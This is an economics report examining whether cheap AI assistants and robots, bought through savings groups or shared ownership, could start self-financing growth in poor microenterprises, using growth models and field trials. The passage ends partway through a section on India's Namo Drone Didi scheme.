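# Can cheap AI tools start self-financing growth in poor small businesses?

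## The claim, the businesses and the tools

A microenterprise is a business with few or no paid workers, usually run by its owner, such as a market stall, tailor's shop or snack cart. Hundreds of millions of people in poor countries live off such businesses. For decades economists, charities and lenders have tried to raise the owners' earnings with small loans, cash grants, livestock and training. A newer proposal is to use cheap artificial intelligence. An assistant on a phone could do the work of a bookkeeper or marketing adviser whom the owner could never afford to hire, and a cheap robot might one day do some of the lifting and stitching. The owner could pay for each new tool with the extra income from the last one.

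### The claim

In its strongest form the claim is a chain of steps:

1. Several owners who cannot each afford a tool pay small, regular sums into a common pot.
2. The pot buys the tool, and the owners share it or take turns to receive one.
3. The tool raises each owner's monthly profit by more than it costs to run and replace.
4. The owners put part of the extra profit back into their businesses, or into the next pot.
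5. The next tool raises profit again, and the cycle carries on with no further money from donors or lenders.

This report calls this chain the loop. It can fail at any link, and a failure at the fourth link is easy to miss. If an AI assistant helps a trader waste less stock and she spends the savings on school fees, she is better off, and the fees may well be the best use of the money. But her income rises once and then levels off, while the loop is supposed to produce compounding growth, in which each gain finances the next and income keeps rising.

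Nobody appears to have run a long trial of the whole loop. The evidence on its individual steps comes mostly from trials of other purchases, such as shop stock, sewing machines and cows, and from a handful of trials of AI advice. How far the results for other purchases apply to an AI tool depends on how similar the purchases are.

Published versions of the claim cover only parts of it. The closest one about a single shop is a newspaper column by Cameron Crowther, who heads a Utah nonprofit that teaches people in developing countries to start businesses. In *The technology that could finally break the poverty cycle*, Crowther (2025) argues that these owners have plenty of ambition but lack expertise and tools. He imagines a shopkeeper in rural India asking an assistant, in her own language, to analyse her sales, and a textile merchant in Guatemala using AI to time his purchases. He gives no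 profit figures for these examples and does not propose pooling or reinvestment. He acknowledges that microfinance once raised similar hopes, and careful evaluations found modest average effects. He responds that a loan supplies only money, while AI supplies competence. This claim can be tested, though Crowther has an interest in it because his nonprofit teaches business skills.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies a related idea to whole countries. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year during the five to ten years after very powerful AI arrives. He attributes half of that growth to better economic decisions, by "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half to the natural spread of new technologies, much as mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity.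 For the first half, he cites the precedent of East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year late in the twentieth century. He says 20% growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in the same five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, it would give roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the comparison with China holds only after about ten years, and only if population growth doesn't reduce the gain per head.

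Amodei says this is "not what happens by default". He is less confident about economies than about inventing technologies, because intelligence may not overcome the constraints that people, corruption and weak institutions place on an economy. His mechanism also works through ministries and markets, while the self-financing loop depends on a tailor's savings. So even if a country grew by 20% a year, we would learn little about whether the tailor could have financed her own share of that growth.

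### The case that poor countries lack what AI needs

A 2026 article in the newsletter Under Development, subtitled "Poor countries stand to gain less than rich ones", makes a sceptical case. Its first argument is about complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and AI models work worse in languages other than English. Firms also need the capacity to act on advice. In a randomised experiment with Indian textile firms, free hands-on consulting raised productivity by 17%, but most firms never took up such practices on their own, although the knowledge was freely available.

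The second argument is that AI helps office work most, and poor countries have little of it. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, against 3% in high-income ones. The third is that lack of knowledge is often not what holds people back. A review of trials of farm advice found that the programmes often taught farmers new things and changed what they did, but had inconsistent effects on harvests and profits, often because the farmers had no credit to buy inputs or no market for a surplus.

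One reply is that if AI is useful enough, investors will supply whatever else is missing, such as power lines, because AI will make it profitable. The newsletter's writer answers that electricity has been useful for 140 years and 600 million Africans still lack it. The writer argues that where several things are missing at once, nobody earns much by fixing one.

The argument about office work is the weakest of these objections to the loop. A woman who runs a shop alone is also its buyer, bookkeeper and advertiser, but no occupational statistics count those hours as office work. The argument about what holds people back is much stronger. Both sides cite M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service that lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty. Crowther takes it as evidence that having a phone turns would-be entrepreneurs into business owners. The sceptic thinks M-Pesa worked because it removed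 what was holding people back in Kenya, and that AI mostly won't do the same. Their main disagreement is therefore whether a typical owner lacks know-how, or money and customers.

### The businesses

The International Labour Organization estimates that roughly four in five workers in low-income countries are self-employed, including smallholder farmers, compared with about one in eight in rich countries. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo's *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007) found that 69% of urban households living on under $2 a day in Peru ran a non-farm business, as did around half in Indonesia, Pakistan and Nicaragua. In Hyderabad, India, these were mostly small general stores, tailors, and sellers of fruit, vegetables and milk. Few had paid staff, and their most common equipment was tables, scales and pushcarts.

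Small and medium-sized firms, including microenterprises, provide more than 70% of jobs in developing economies and nearly 35% of output, according to figures collected in *Adopted, not embedded* (Malik, Naz and colleagues, 2026). Those shares imply that a job outside this group produces about four times as much as a job inside it. When the economists Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff surveyed small firms in Sri Lanka in 2005, the average owner made a profit of a little under $40 a month for about fifty hours of work a week.

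Many of these owners would rather have a job. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2010), in *Who Are the Microenterprise Owners?*, compared Sri Lankans who worked alone with wage workers and with the owners of larger firms, on background, ability and attitudes. Between two thirds and three quarters of those working alone resembled the wage workers. The minority who resembled the larger owners were more likely to hire paid staff over the next two and a half years. The loop depends on owners who want to expand and will set money aside to do so. Someone who sells vegetables because no factory is hiring may want a steadier income or a way out of the business, and a better tool does not change that.

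### What the tool costs

Besides paying for a subscription, the owner needs a phone, mobile data, a way to charge the phone, and time to learn the tool and check its answers.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. An owner who asked a hundred such questions a day would have paid $900 a month at the first price and $1.20 at the second.

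Roodman and Bye say their figures should not be treated as exact. Exam scores are an imperfect guide to what work costs in the market. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected in a comment that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall is a subsidy that could end. The fall also applies only to a fixed level of quality, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) includes evidence that the cost of running the strongest models has stayed flat or risen. This probably matters little to a stallholder, who does not need the strongest model to write an advertisement or tally the day's sales.

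Retail prices have moved differently. OpenAI set its standard ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month in 2023 and kept it there as the models behind it improved. In August 2025 it launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees, under $5. The leading chatbots also have free versions with usage limits, so AI already costs many owners nothing.

The phone costs something, and its price is going up. In sub-Saharan Africa the median entry-level smartphone cost $39 in 2024, or 26% of monthly income per head, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Across all low- and middle-income countries the median rose from $50 to $54 between 2023 and 2024, as TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People* reported. Averages flatter the position of the poor. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, calculates that by the end of 2025 a basic internet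 phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. (The sceptical newsletter gives 99% for the same group in sub-Saharan Africa; GSMA's figure is the more recent of the two.)

Since then, phone parts have become much more expensive. Memory chip prices more than doubled in the half-year to early 2026 and rose another 80–90% in the second quarter, to at least three and a half times their level in the third quarter of 2025. GSMA attributes this to demand from AI data centres, so the construction boom that makes AI cheaper to run is also raising the price of phones. GSMA had estimated that a $30 smartphone would make a device affordable for 1.6 billion more people, and a $20 one for 2.2 billion, but it now considers both prices unattainable while memory costs keep rising. TechAfrica News (2026) reported plans to pilot a $40 smartphone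 in six African countries, though rising memory costs are a problem for that price too.

Data falls between the two. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the median price of a mobile data bundle has dropped to 1.2% of income per head worldwide but is still 6.1% in the least developed countries. TelecomLead gives about 2% for sub-Saharan Africa, probably for a smaller bundle. Charging one phone adds almost nothing to the electricity bill of a household on the grid. A household without electricity has to pay somebody else to charge the phone or leave it uncharged.

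Suppose we add these up for an owner who earns about $150 a month, the regional average that the 2024 phone figures imply. She works fifty hours a week, keeps the phone for two years, and spends one hour a week learning and using the assistant instead of doing paid work.

| Part of the tool | Cost over two years | Where the price is heading |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level phone | $39, all at the start | Up sharply in 2026 |
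| Mobile data, at 2% of income | about $70 | Slowly down, still high in the poorest countries |
| AI, free version | $0 | More capable each year |
| AI, cheap plan at the Indian price | about $110 | Depends on the companies |
| AI, standard $20 plan | $480 | Unchanged from 2023 to 2025 |
| Owner's time, one hour a week | about $70 | No reason to fall |

By these rough sums, a 13-fold fall in the cost of AI does not make the tool 13 times cheaper, because even with a free assistant she spends about $180 on other things. The phone is the smallest paid item over two years but the hardest to buy, because she has to pay for it all at once, before the tool has earned anything. A common pot directly addresses only this upfront cost. For somebody in the poorest fifth, with perhaps $50 a month, the standard subscription would take 40% of income, so only the free version is realistic.

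### Who is connected

Coverage is no longer the main obstacle to getting online. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports that mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans, but only 28% use it on a device of their own. Worldwide, 3.1 billion people have coverage but remain offline, and most of them have no internet-enabled phone. GSMA ranks handset cost as the top barrier, followed by lack of digital skills. ITU estimates that in low-income countries only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, and 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

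Owners who have got past these barriers take up AI readily. Malik and colleagues surveyed 3,072 digitally connected women entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries and found that 82% used AI in the business and 41% paid for at least one tool. The benefit they named most often was saving time (69%), while only 18% reported lower costs. Among frequent users, 66% used AI for marketing, 40% for bookkeeping and finance, and 33% for operations. Malik and colleagues recommend making it easier to learn and experiment with AI before trying to lower subscription prices, because these women tended to pay once they had seen a benefit.

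In the survey, 45% of women who used AI for bookkeeping, finance or operations reported higher sales or revenue, against 25% of those who used it only for other things. This difference would support the case for self-financing growth if the tools caused it, but the survey can't establish that. An owner who keeps proper books is likely to be better organised, better educated or running a bigger business, and her sales might have grown anyway.

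### How to read a randomised trial

A randomised trial can estimate how much a tool changes profits on average. Researchers might recruit 1,000 owners and hold a lottery to pick the 500 who receive the tool, grant or loan. Because the choice is random, the two groups should start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later gap in average profit is evidence of what the tool did. A small firm's profit swings a great deal from month to month, so a trial needs many owners or many visits to detect a modest gain. Researchers usually compare everyone the lottery picked with everyone it passed over, so if a third of the winners use the tool and each user gains $30 a month, the average gain is $10. The same average could also mean that every owner gained $10, that one in ten gained $100 and the rest nothing, or that half gained $40 and the other half lost $20. In the second case,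 a tenth of the owners might be able to finance their next purchase alone. In the third, if owners pooled money for the tool, half of them paid for something that made them poorer. The trial can't show directly which case holds, because nobody can observe the same owner both with and without the tool at the same time. Researchers look for indirect evidence by comparing the average gain between groups they defined in advance, such as men and women or owners with high and low starting profits, or by comparing the whole spread of profits in the two halves of the trial.

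## When one purchase pays for the next

Suppose a trial finds that a tool raises owners' profits. Three quantities then determine whether the extra profit can pay for the next purchase and the ones after it. The return to capital is the extra monthly profit from one more dollar of stock, tools or equipment. The reinvestment share is the fraction of that profit that goes back into the business instead of to the household. Depreciation is the fraction of the capital that wears out, spoils or goes missing each month.

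### The growth formula

Call the return r, the reinvestment share s and depreciation δ. Each month every dollar of capital brings in s·r of new capital and loses δ to wear, so the capital grows at the rate

g = s·r − δ

Here r is a gross return, before depreciation. Suppose a tailor has $900 of machines, cloth and thread, which earn 5% a month and depreciate by 2%. She earns $45 a month and loses $18 to depreciation. If she reinvests all $45, her capital grows by $27, which is 3% a month or about 43% a year. If she reinvests only 30%, or $13.50, her capital shrinks by 0.5% a month, to about $850 after a year, despite the high return.

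Her break-even share is δ/r, or 40%. If she earned 10% a month, she would need to reinvest only a fifth of her earnings. The share rises when equipment wears out faster. An entry-level phone that lasts two years loses about 4% of its price a month, so an owner who earned 5% a month on it would have to set aside more than 80% of the earnings to replace it.

Purchases can rarely be spread out this evenly. If a sewing machine costs $500, the tailor has to save $27 a month for about nineteen months to buy it. Meanwhile the cash earns nothing, and she may have to spend it if a child falls ill.

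### Why growth runs out

With a fixed r, the tailor's ten-thousandth dollar earns as much as her first. Ten years of full reinvestment at 3% a month would give her about $31,000 of machines and cloth, and she would still have only two hands. Economists commonly allow for this by writing income as

y = A·k^α

where y is the monthly income of the business and k is its capital. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the return falls as capital piles up. A covers everything that lets the same capital and the same hours produce more, such as skill, a good pitch or better information.

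Suppose α is 0.3 and the tailor makes $150 a month from her own work and her $900 of capital combined. Doubling her capital would raise her income by only 23%. The return on one more dollar is α·y/k, which is 5 cents a month at $900, as before. It falls to 3.1 cents at $1,800 and 1.9 cents at $3,600, which is less than the 2 cents a month the dollar loses to wear.

Now suppose that she puts 12% of her whole income back into the business, or $18 a month. Wear takes the same $18, and growth stops. In general it stops where

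s·y = δ·k

with s now meaning the share of all business income. (The $18 is 40% of the $45 that her capital earns, so this is the same break-even as before.) With less than $900 she would be adding more than she loses and would grow. With more, she would lose more than she adds and drift back down. She can stay at $900 for years while the next dollar would still earn 5% a month, which is why a high measured return to capital does not by itself mean that small firms are growing.

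The economist Robert Solow worked out this resting point in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). He was describing a whole economy and measured output after replacing worn-out capital, so in his version capital per worker is limited by a growing workforce that has to share it. In a one-woman business the number of workers is fixed, and the limit comes from wear. Solow also drew a curve with three resting points, the middle one unstable, which is the S-shape behind the idea of a poverty trap. Feedback between earnings and investment does not produce that shape on its own. As Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues point out in *Poverty Traps*, it can settle at a single level, which may be low.

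### A better tool and a bigger stock

An AI adviser that works would mostly raise A, because it would help the tailor price better, waste less cloth or find buyers without adding machines. A cash grant raises k, which has very different consequences.

Suppose the adviser raises A by 10%. Her income goes from $150 to $165 at once. She still puts back 12%, which is now $19.80, so her capital grows by $1.80 a month at first, or 0.2%. That growth slightly raises her income and reinvestment, and the cycle continues until her reinvestment only covers wear. In the long run, her income and capital are both multiplied by 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which is 1.146. Her income ends at about $172, up roughly 15%, and her capital at about $1,030. About two thirds of the income gain comes on the first day, and half of the remaining $7 takes about four years.

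In this example, the first gain does finance more capital, which raises her income further. But each further gain is much smaller than the last, and together they amount to a one-off gain. The tool's costs reduce it too. Even a free assistant costs her about $180 over two years, or $7.50 a month, which is half of the first $15.

A grant of $300 in stock would raise her capital to $1,200 and her income to about $164, nearly as much as with the adviser. But wear would then take $24 a month, and the 12% of her income that she reinvests would be under $20. Her stock would therefore shrink, and half of the extra income would be gone in a little over four years. In *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, Kraay and McKenzie (2014) explain that if a country has only one resting point, more capital alone has no long-run effect, while a change in a fundamental such as A has a lasting one. This is an argument for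 AI advice over cash, provided that the advice works and she keeps using it.

She could also double her reinvestment share to 24%, which would raise her income by 35%, to about $202. She would first have to cut what she takes home from $132 a month to $114, and her income would still stop growing there.

### When growth does not stop

If α equals 1, income is simply A·k. Each added dollar of capital earns the same return, so the growth rate stays at s·r − δ indefinitely, which is the compounding growth the loop is supposed to produce. In Solow's model, a higher saving rate changes only the level at which income settles, but in Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990), it changes the growth rate itself. The same goes for a better tool. If the tailor had constant returns and reinvested 60% of what her capital earned, she would grow by 1% a month. A tool that raised her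 return by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%, would lift that to 1.3% a month, or from about 13% a year to 17%, indefinitely.

According to Johns Hopkins University's *Generic Analysis of Endogenous Growth Models*, growth can continue forever without outside improvements in technology only if there are constant returns to some set of inputs that can all be accumulated together forever. Rebelo showed that a core of capital goods is enough, provided people can produce them without using anything in fixed supply, such as land. For the tailor, the fixed inputs are her own hours and attention, the space in her stall and the number of people nearby who want clothes altered.

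Growth may continue despite falling returns for two reasons. First, returns may fall but stay above zero. Solow included a case in which each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, yet income per head rises without limit because saving always exceeds the break-even amount. For the tailor, this requires that income per dollar of capital, y/k, never drop below δ/s. Second, if she can find workers at the going wage, she can add a worker along with a second machine, which may then earn about as much as the first. The number of workers she can supervise and the size of her market still limit her growth, but that limit is a long way off. Most owners are not growing this way now.

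Economists who expect AI to bring very fast growth are in effect arguing that it will push α, the exponent on capital, towards 1. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats production as a set of necessary tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and in his model α is the machines' share of the tasks. While people still have to do some of the tasks, their labour limits how much extra machines can add to output. Once machines do everything, the economy grows at s·q − δ, where s is the share of output invested, q is the yearly output of one dollar of machinery and δ is the depreciation rate. His central figure, taken from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is growth of 18% a year, with q at 0.5, an investment share of 56% and depreciation of 10%. He says that he has no credible estimate of q for a fully automated economy, and that with a 25% investment share and 5% depreciation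 the same growth would need a q of 0.92.

The table applies the same idea to the tailor, showing the long-run effect of a tool that raises A by 10% for different values of α, with wear at 2% a month.

| Value of α | Long-run rise in income | Time for half of the rise that follows the first 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | about 4 years |
| 0.6 | 27% | about 7 years |
| 0.9 | 159% | about 37 years |
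| 1 | no limit | growth never stops |

Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 would greatly change how a tailor's shop works, but its owner would still get a one-off gain. Most of the difference comes when the figure is very close to 1.

A itself could also keep rising, and income with it, as AI companies release better models and the free versions improve. If that raised the tailor's A by 3% every year, her income would grow by about 4.3% a year (3% divided by 1 − α) for as long as the improvements lasted. These improvements might matter more to her than anything she buys, but somebody else would be paying for them, and her reinvestment would add only 1.3 of the 4.3 points.

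### The second adviser and the second robot

Advice probably cannot keep raising A like that. A second copy of the same assistant would only give the tailor answers she could already get from the first for free. Better models would help, but each upgrade would probably help less than the last. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical work and intelligence complement each other, so the gains from more intelligence level off when the physical side stays the same. One of their examples is food, which takes a cook and a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much we enjoy eating.

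A hypothetical snack cart illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose its output is 2/(1/P + 1/I), where P is its physical capacity and I is the quality of its decisions. Both start at 1, so output does too. Doubling I raises output to 1.33, and doubling it again raises output to 1.6. Perfect decisions would raise output only to 2, because the cart still has one burner and one cook. Doubling both P and I would also raise output to 2, and each further doubling of both would double output again.

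Kording and Marinescu assume in their baseline that intelligence and physical work complement each other, but they do not prove it. In their model, if intelligence can replace physical work, the gains need not level off. An owner who sells translations or designs online may be closer to that case than one who sells fried dough. For the usual stall or workshop, the baseline assumption implies that the profit from an AI adviser has to go into something else, such as more stock, a second burner or a helper. The adviser can be an excellent first purchase, but self-financing growth would still depend on what a dollar spent on ordinary stock earns.

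A robot is different, because a second one can do another shift's worth of stitching. It counts as part of k, and it can relieve the shortage of labour that makes α low. In the growth models, replacing labour with capital is the decisive step. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy where capital can replace labour in producing more capital, so machines build machines without diminishing returns. When they add a fixed input, which they call land, output approaches a ceiling if technology doesn't improve.

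The tailor's robot sews shirts, and she has to sell them to buy the next robot, so her growth depends on her customers. Suppose a robot costs $1,000, loses 2% of its value a month and could earn $80 a month after cloth and power if it were always busy. At full use the gross return is 8% a month. If she finds buyers for only a quarter of what it can make, it earns $20, which just covers the wear, and a second robot would earn nothing. Power cuts and late cloth deliveries also reduce her earnings by leaving the robot idle. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about whole economies, arguing that the weakest links limit output, so large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. A street-market business depends on fewer links than an economy does, but its owner has less control over them.

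### Borrowing

An owner who borrows for a tool has to clear a higher bar. If the loan costs i a month, the tool adds to her wealth only when

r > δ + i

If the tailor's tools return 5% a month and lose 2% to wear, any loan that costs more than 3% a month makes her poorer. In Rebelo's model, the interest rate on loans of capital settles at the return minus depreciation, so the last borrower gains nothing. In practice, rates for small borrowers rarely settle this way, and an owner with few tools may earn a return far above the rate she pays. Borrowing then speeds up the loop. If the tailor matched her own $900 with a $900 loan at 2% a month and still earned 5% on all of it, she would clear $36 a month after wear and interest instead of $27.

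An owner can struggle to pay the instalments even when the purchase is profitable overall. If she buys a $100 tool with a one-year loan at 2% a month, she pays about $9.50 a month. The tool earns $5 a month, so she has to find the other $4.50 from the rest of her income, and the tool's earnings can't pay for anything else during that year. If its earnings never dipped, the tool would need about 26 months to pay off the loan by itself. A small loan with quick repayments therefore suits stock that sells within weeks much better than a machine that pays back over years.

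### What the loop needs

The loop can pay for itself only if all of these conditions hold, though the sixth applies only to owners who borrow and the seventh only to large purchases.

1. Owners can save together reliably enough to buy the first tool, and can agree on who uses it.
2. Owners act on what an AI assistant tells them, and their profit rises by more than the phone, the data and their time cost. For an owner on $150 a month that is roughly 5% of income.
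3. A machine or robot has enough work to cover its wear and running costs in places where a pair of hands is cheap.
4. The next dollar still pays after the first purchase. The return r has to stay above δ as capital grows, and well above it if the household is to take anything home.
5. Owners put back more than δ/r of what their capital earns, which is 40% in the tailor's case.
6. Anyone who borrows earns more than δ + i, and can meet the instalments before the tool has paid for itself.
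7. When the next step is a lumpy investment, meaning a purchase such as a cow or a machine that cannot be made in small pieces, the owner can get to its full price before an emergency uses up the money.
8. Enough people buy the extra output, and they are not just the neighbours' old customers.

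## Buying tools as a group

The loop starts when owners save together and agree on who uses what they buy. People in many societies already save together. At each meeting of a rotating savings group, every member pays in the same sum and a different member takes the whole pot, until everyone has had a turn.

### Ten members and a $100 tool

Suppose ten stallholders can each spare $10 a month, and each wants a tool that costs $100. A stallholder who saves alone buys it in month ten. If the ten pool their savings, they can buy one tool a month, and the average wait falls from ten months to five and a half. If each tool earns $5 a month, the members get 45 extra months of use between them, worth $225. The first member to buy gets $45 of that, while the last gets nothing because she still waits until month ten.

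In *The economics of rotating savings and credit associations* (1993), Besley, Coate and Loury compared groups that draw lots for the pot with groups whose members bid for it. They considered people who cannot borrow and want something they can't buy in pieces. Their example was a durable good for the home, but a tool has the same problem. Both kinds of group left members better off than saving alone. Under a reasonable assumption about preferences, people with the same tastes do better with lots, though that may not hold when tastes differ. Their follow-up, *Rotating Savings and Credit Associations, Credit Markets and Efficiency* (1994), found that neither kind is efficient, so some other use of the same savings would serve the members better.

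The group takes in $1,000 over ten months and pays out $1,000, so it creates no new money. Early members gain because they use later members' savings free of charge. Pooling therefore shortens the wait for the first tool without changing what the tool earns. If members also put every dollar the tools earned into the pot, so that no household took anything out of the loop, the tenth tool would arrive in month nine. By the end of month ten, the group would own twelve tools instead of ten, ignoring wear.

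The last member also carries the most risk. After the first month, the first member has received $100 and paid $10, so she owes the others $90. If she then stops paying, each of the other nine pays $100 over the ten months but receives only $90, which is not enough to buy the tool. If the group breaks up after month five, five members have each paid $50 and received nothing.

Pooling savings helps more with expensive tools. The tailor saving $27 a month needed about nineteen months to buy a $500 sewing machine alone. In a group of ten tailors like her, the average wait would be just under eleven months. She would also hand over her savings every month, so she couldn't spend them on something else. That helps her reach the full price, but if a child falls ill, she may not have the money because it has gone toward someone else's machine.

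### What trials of savings groups found

The groups that aid organisations promote try to deal with that last problem. The charity CARE developed the standard model in Mali in the early 1990s. Members save each week and can borrow from the fund at interest without waiting for a turn. At the end of a cycle of roughly a year, they share out the savings and interest. Many groups also keep a small emergency fund.

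Karlan, Savonitto and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of savings groups on the lives of the poor*, tested this model in Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. They divided the study areas into 561 clusters of one or two villages and randomly chose 282, where CARE and its partners promoted savings groups. After two to three years, about 32% of the women surveyed in those clusters had joined a group, compared with 6% in the other clusters. The comparison covers everyone in the chosen villages, whether or not they joined.

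Household business profits rose by $5.60 a month, or 24%. All amounts from this trial are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for low local prices. If the whole gain had gone to the extra quarter of women who joined, each would have earned about $22 more a month. Karlan and colleagues did not make that calculation, because neighbours outside the groups may have benefited too. Most of these businesses were seasonal, and the average household ran one for little more than two months a year.

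The trial found no rise in household income, consumption or assets. The income estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the extra profit, but the asset estimate was much more precise and almost exactly zero. The asset result matters more for the loop because it means that two or three years of saving together and higher business profits had not left households with more equipment.

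Members typically paid in 66 to 84 cents a week. The median payout at the end of a cycle was $38.50, and the median loan was $19.70, at a flat charge of 10%. Members most often said loans were for business (29%) and payouts were for farming (22%), followed by food and school costs. A $39 phone sells for close to the world price, so a payout of $38.50 in these adjusted dollars would not buy one.

Other trials had mixed results. Beaman, Karlan and Thuysbaert's *Saving for a (not so) Rainy Day* found that savings groups in Mali helped households eat more reliably and keep a reserve, but found no overall rise in income or spending. Karlan and colleagues mention a separate trial in Malawi that found higher business income and consumption, and larger houses. There is good evidence that savings groups help people cope with bad months, but weaker evidence that they make people richer.

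Savings groups also use some outside money. CARE's programme cost $20 to $26 per member over 22 months in Malawi and Uganda. In Mali, groups that started by word of mouth worked less well than those with trained organisers. A study in Kenya found a cheaper method, in which members paid a local agent themselves. Those groups saved, borrowed and invested more, probably because they attracted people more interested in business.

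### Guaranteeing each other's loans

A group that can't wait until it has saved enough can borrow together. Many lenders used to require members to guarantee each other's loans, which is called group liability. This should help repayment, because neighbours know who is reliable and have a reason to press each other to pay. It might also put off careful borrowers, who don't want to pay for careless ones.

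*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. In the first, the bank stopped requiring members to guarantee each other's loans in 80 of 169 existing lending centres, and kept everything else, including the weekly meetings. Default did not rise over three years. The centres without the guarantee kept more of their new clients and, according to the research network J-PAL, were 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve. But loans to existing clients were about 14% smaller.

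In the second trial, the bank was expanding into new villages, and Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability, or a switch from group to individual liability after the first loan. Default was again about the same under all three arrangements. Loan officers opened centres in 27 of the 43 villages assigned to group liability but in only 41 of the other 81, apparently because they did not want to lend without guarantors.

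These trials measured repayment, loan size and membership, but not whether either kind of loan raised the earnings of borrowers' businesses. For a group buying a shared tool, they suggest that members may not need to be liable for each other's debts to pay on time. But a bank can threaten to refuse defaulters another loan, which a group of stallholders with a cash box cannot do. Clients with weak ties to other members were also more likely to fall behind once the group guarantee was removed, so the result may not hold for a group of near-strangers.

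### One tool with ten owners

A rotating group of ten ends with ten tools, each with one owner. Under joint ownership, ten people buy one tool and share it. This cuts the price per person by 90% but brings new problems.

One of them is scheduling. If a shared sewing machine can run sixty hours a week, each of ten tailors gets six hours. That may suit them in a quiet month, but in the week before a festival all ten want it at once. Scheduling is harder with farm machines, because pests and rain reach everybody's fields at about the same time.

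Upkeep is a harder problem. An owner who makes $150 a month working fifty hours a week earns about 70 cents an hour. Suppose an hour spent cleaning and oiling the machine prevents $4 of wear. A sole owner would do it, but one of ten equal owners would give up 70 cents of her time to save herself 40 cents, and the other nine would get the remaining $3.60. Each of them therefore has a reason to leave the job to somebody else, which is called free riding, and the machine wears out early although all ten would gain if they took turns. Friends and relatives can often prevent this by checking on each other. Larger groups usually need a rule, such as an hourly fee that pays a caretaker and builds a repair fund.

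A group that charges by the hour is close to running a rental business. In ordinary renting, one person owns the machine and bears the whole loss if it is neglected, so she has good reason to look after it. The price allocates time to those who need it most. Renters need no savings to start, and they keep any profit above the fee, but they build up no ownership of the machine.

### Machine rental among Ugandan carpenters

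Renting of this kind can develop without an organized scheme. Bassi, Muoio and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Scale Collectively*, interviewed the owners of 1,115 carpentry, metalwork and grain-milling firms in Ugandan towns in 2018 and 2019. These firms have about five workers each, more than a typical microenterprise. The carpenters' thickness planer, which shaves boards to an even thickness, costs about $4,000, or eighteen months of an average firm's profit. Fewer than 10% of the firms that make doors own one, and more than half rent one.

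Owners have machine time to spare. A carpentry firm that owns a machine uses it for about 24 hours a week on average and rents it out for another 11. It often rents to direct competitors, since the average workshop has about 26 other carpenters within 500 metres. Bassi and colleagues suggest that owners accept this because customers are local and the owners could not sell many more doors themselves, so the rent is worth more to them than the lost trade.

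Renting is common in carpentry and rare in the other two trades:

| Trade | Average price of a machine | Hours a week one firm uses it | Types of machine used | Types rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpentry | $1,642 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Metalwork | $221 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Grain milling | $871 | 45 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The hours are those each firm spends on its main product. A mill runs all week, so its owner has no spare machine time to sell, and a metalworker can buy most of what he needs. Sharing saves money when a machine is expensive and often idle. A phone is neither expensive nor idle, and a cheap robot would be idle only if its owner had too few customers.

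Bassi and colleagues compared how many hours owners and renters use the same machines, and estimate that carrying the wood over, waiting and similar costs add about 40% to the rental price. Using a model of the whole trade, they also estimate that a perfect rental market would raise output by 17.5% compared with no renting, and that the existing market already achieves more than half of that gain. These figures come from a survey and a model, without random assignment of machines, so the carpenters who use more machines may be better at the job in ways the survey didn't measure. The link between machine use and revenue did hold up when the researchers allowed for the owner's management skill.

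The loop can continue through the planer's owner, who earns money both from her own work and from renting the machine out. She can put the rental income towards the next machine. The carpenter who rents the planer makes better doors and earns more revenue per worker without waiting eighteen months, but he still has to pay for the next machine out of his own profit.

### India's drones for women's groups

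Under India's Namo Drone Didi scheme (*didi* means elder sister), the government planned to supply 15,000 crop-spraying drones to women's self-help groups, which are village groups that save and borrow together. One member trains for fifteen days as the pilot, and farmers pay her by the acre. A federation of the groups owns the drone, according to News On Air's *15,000 drones to be provided to women self-help groups* (2024).

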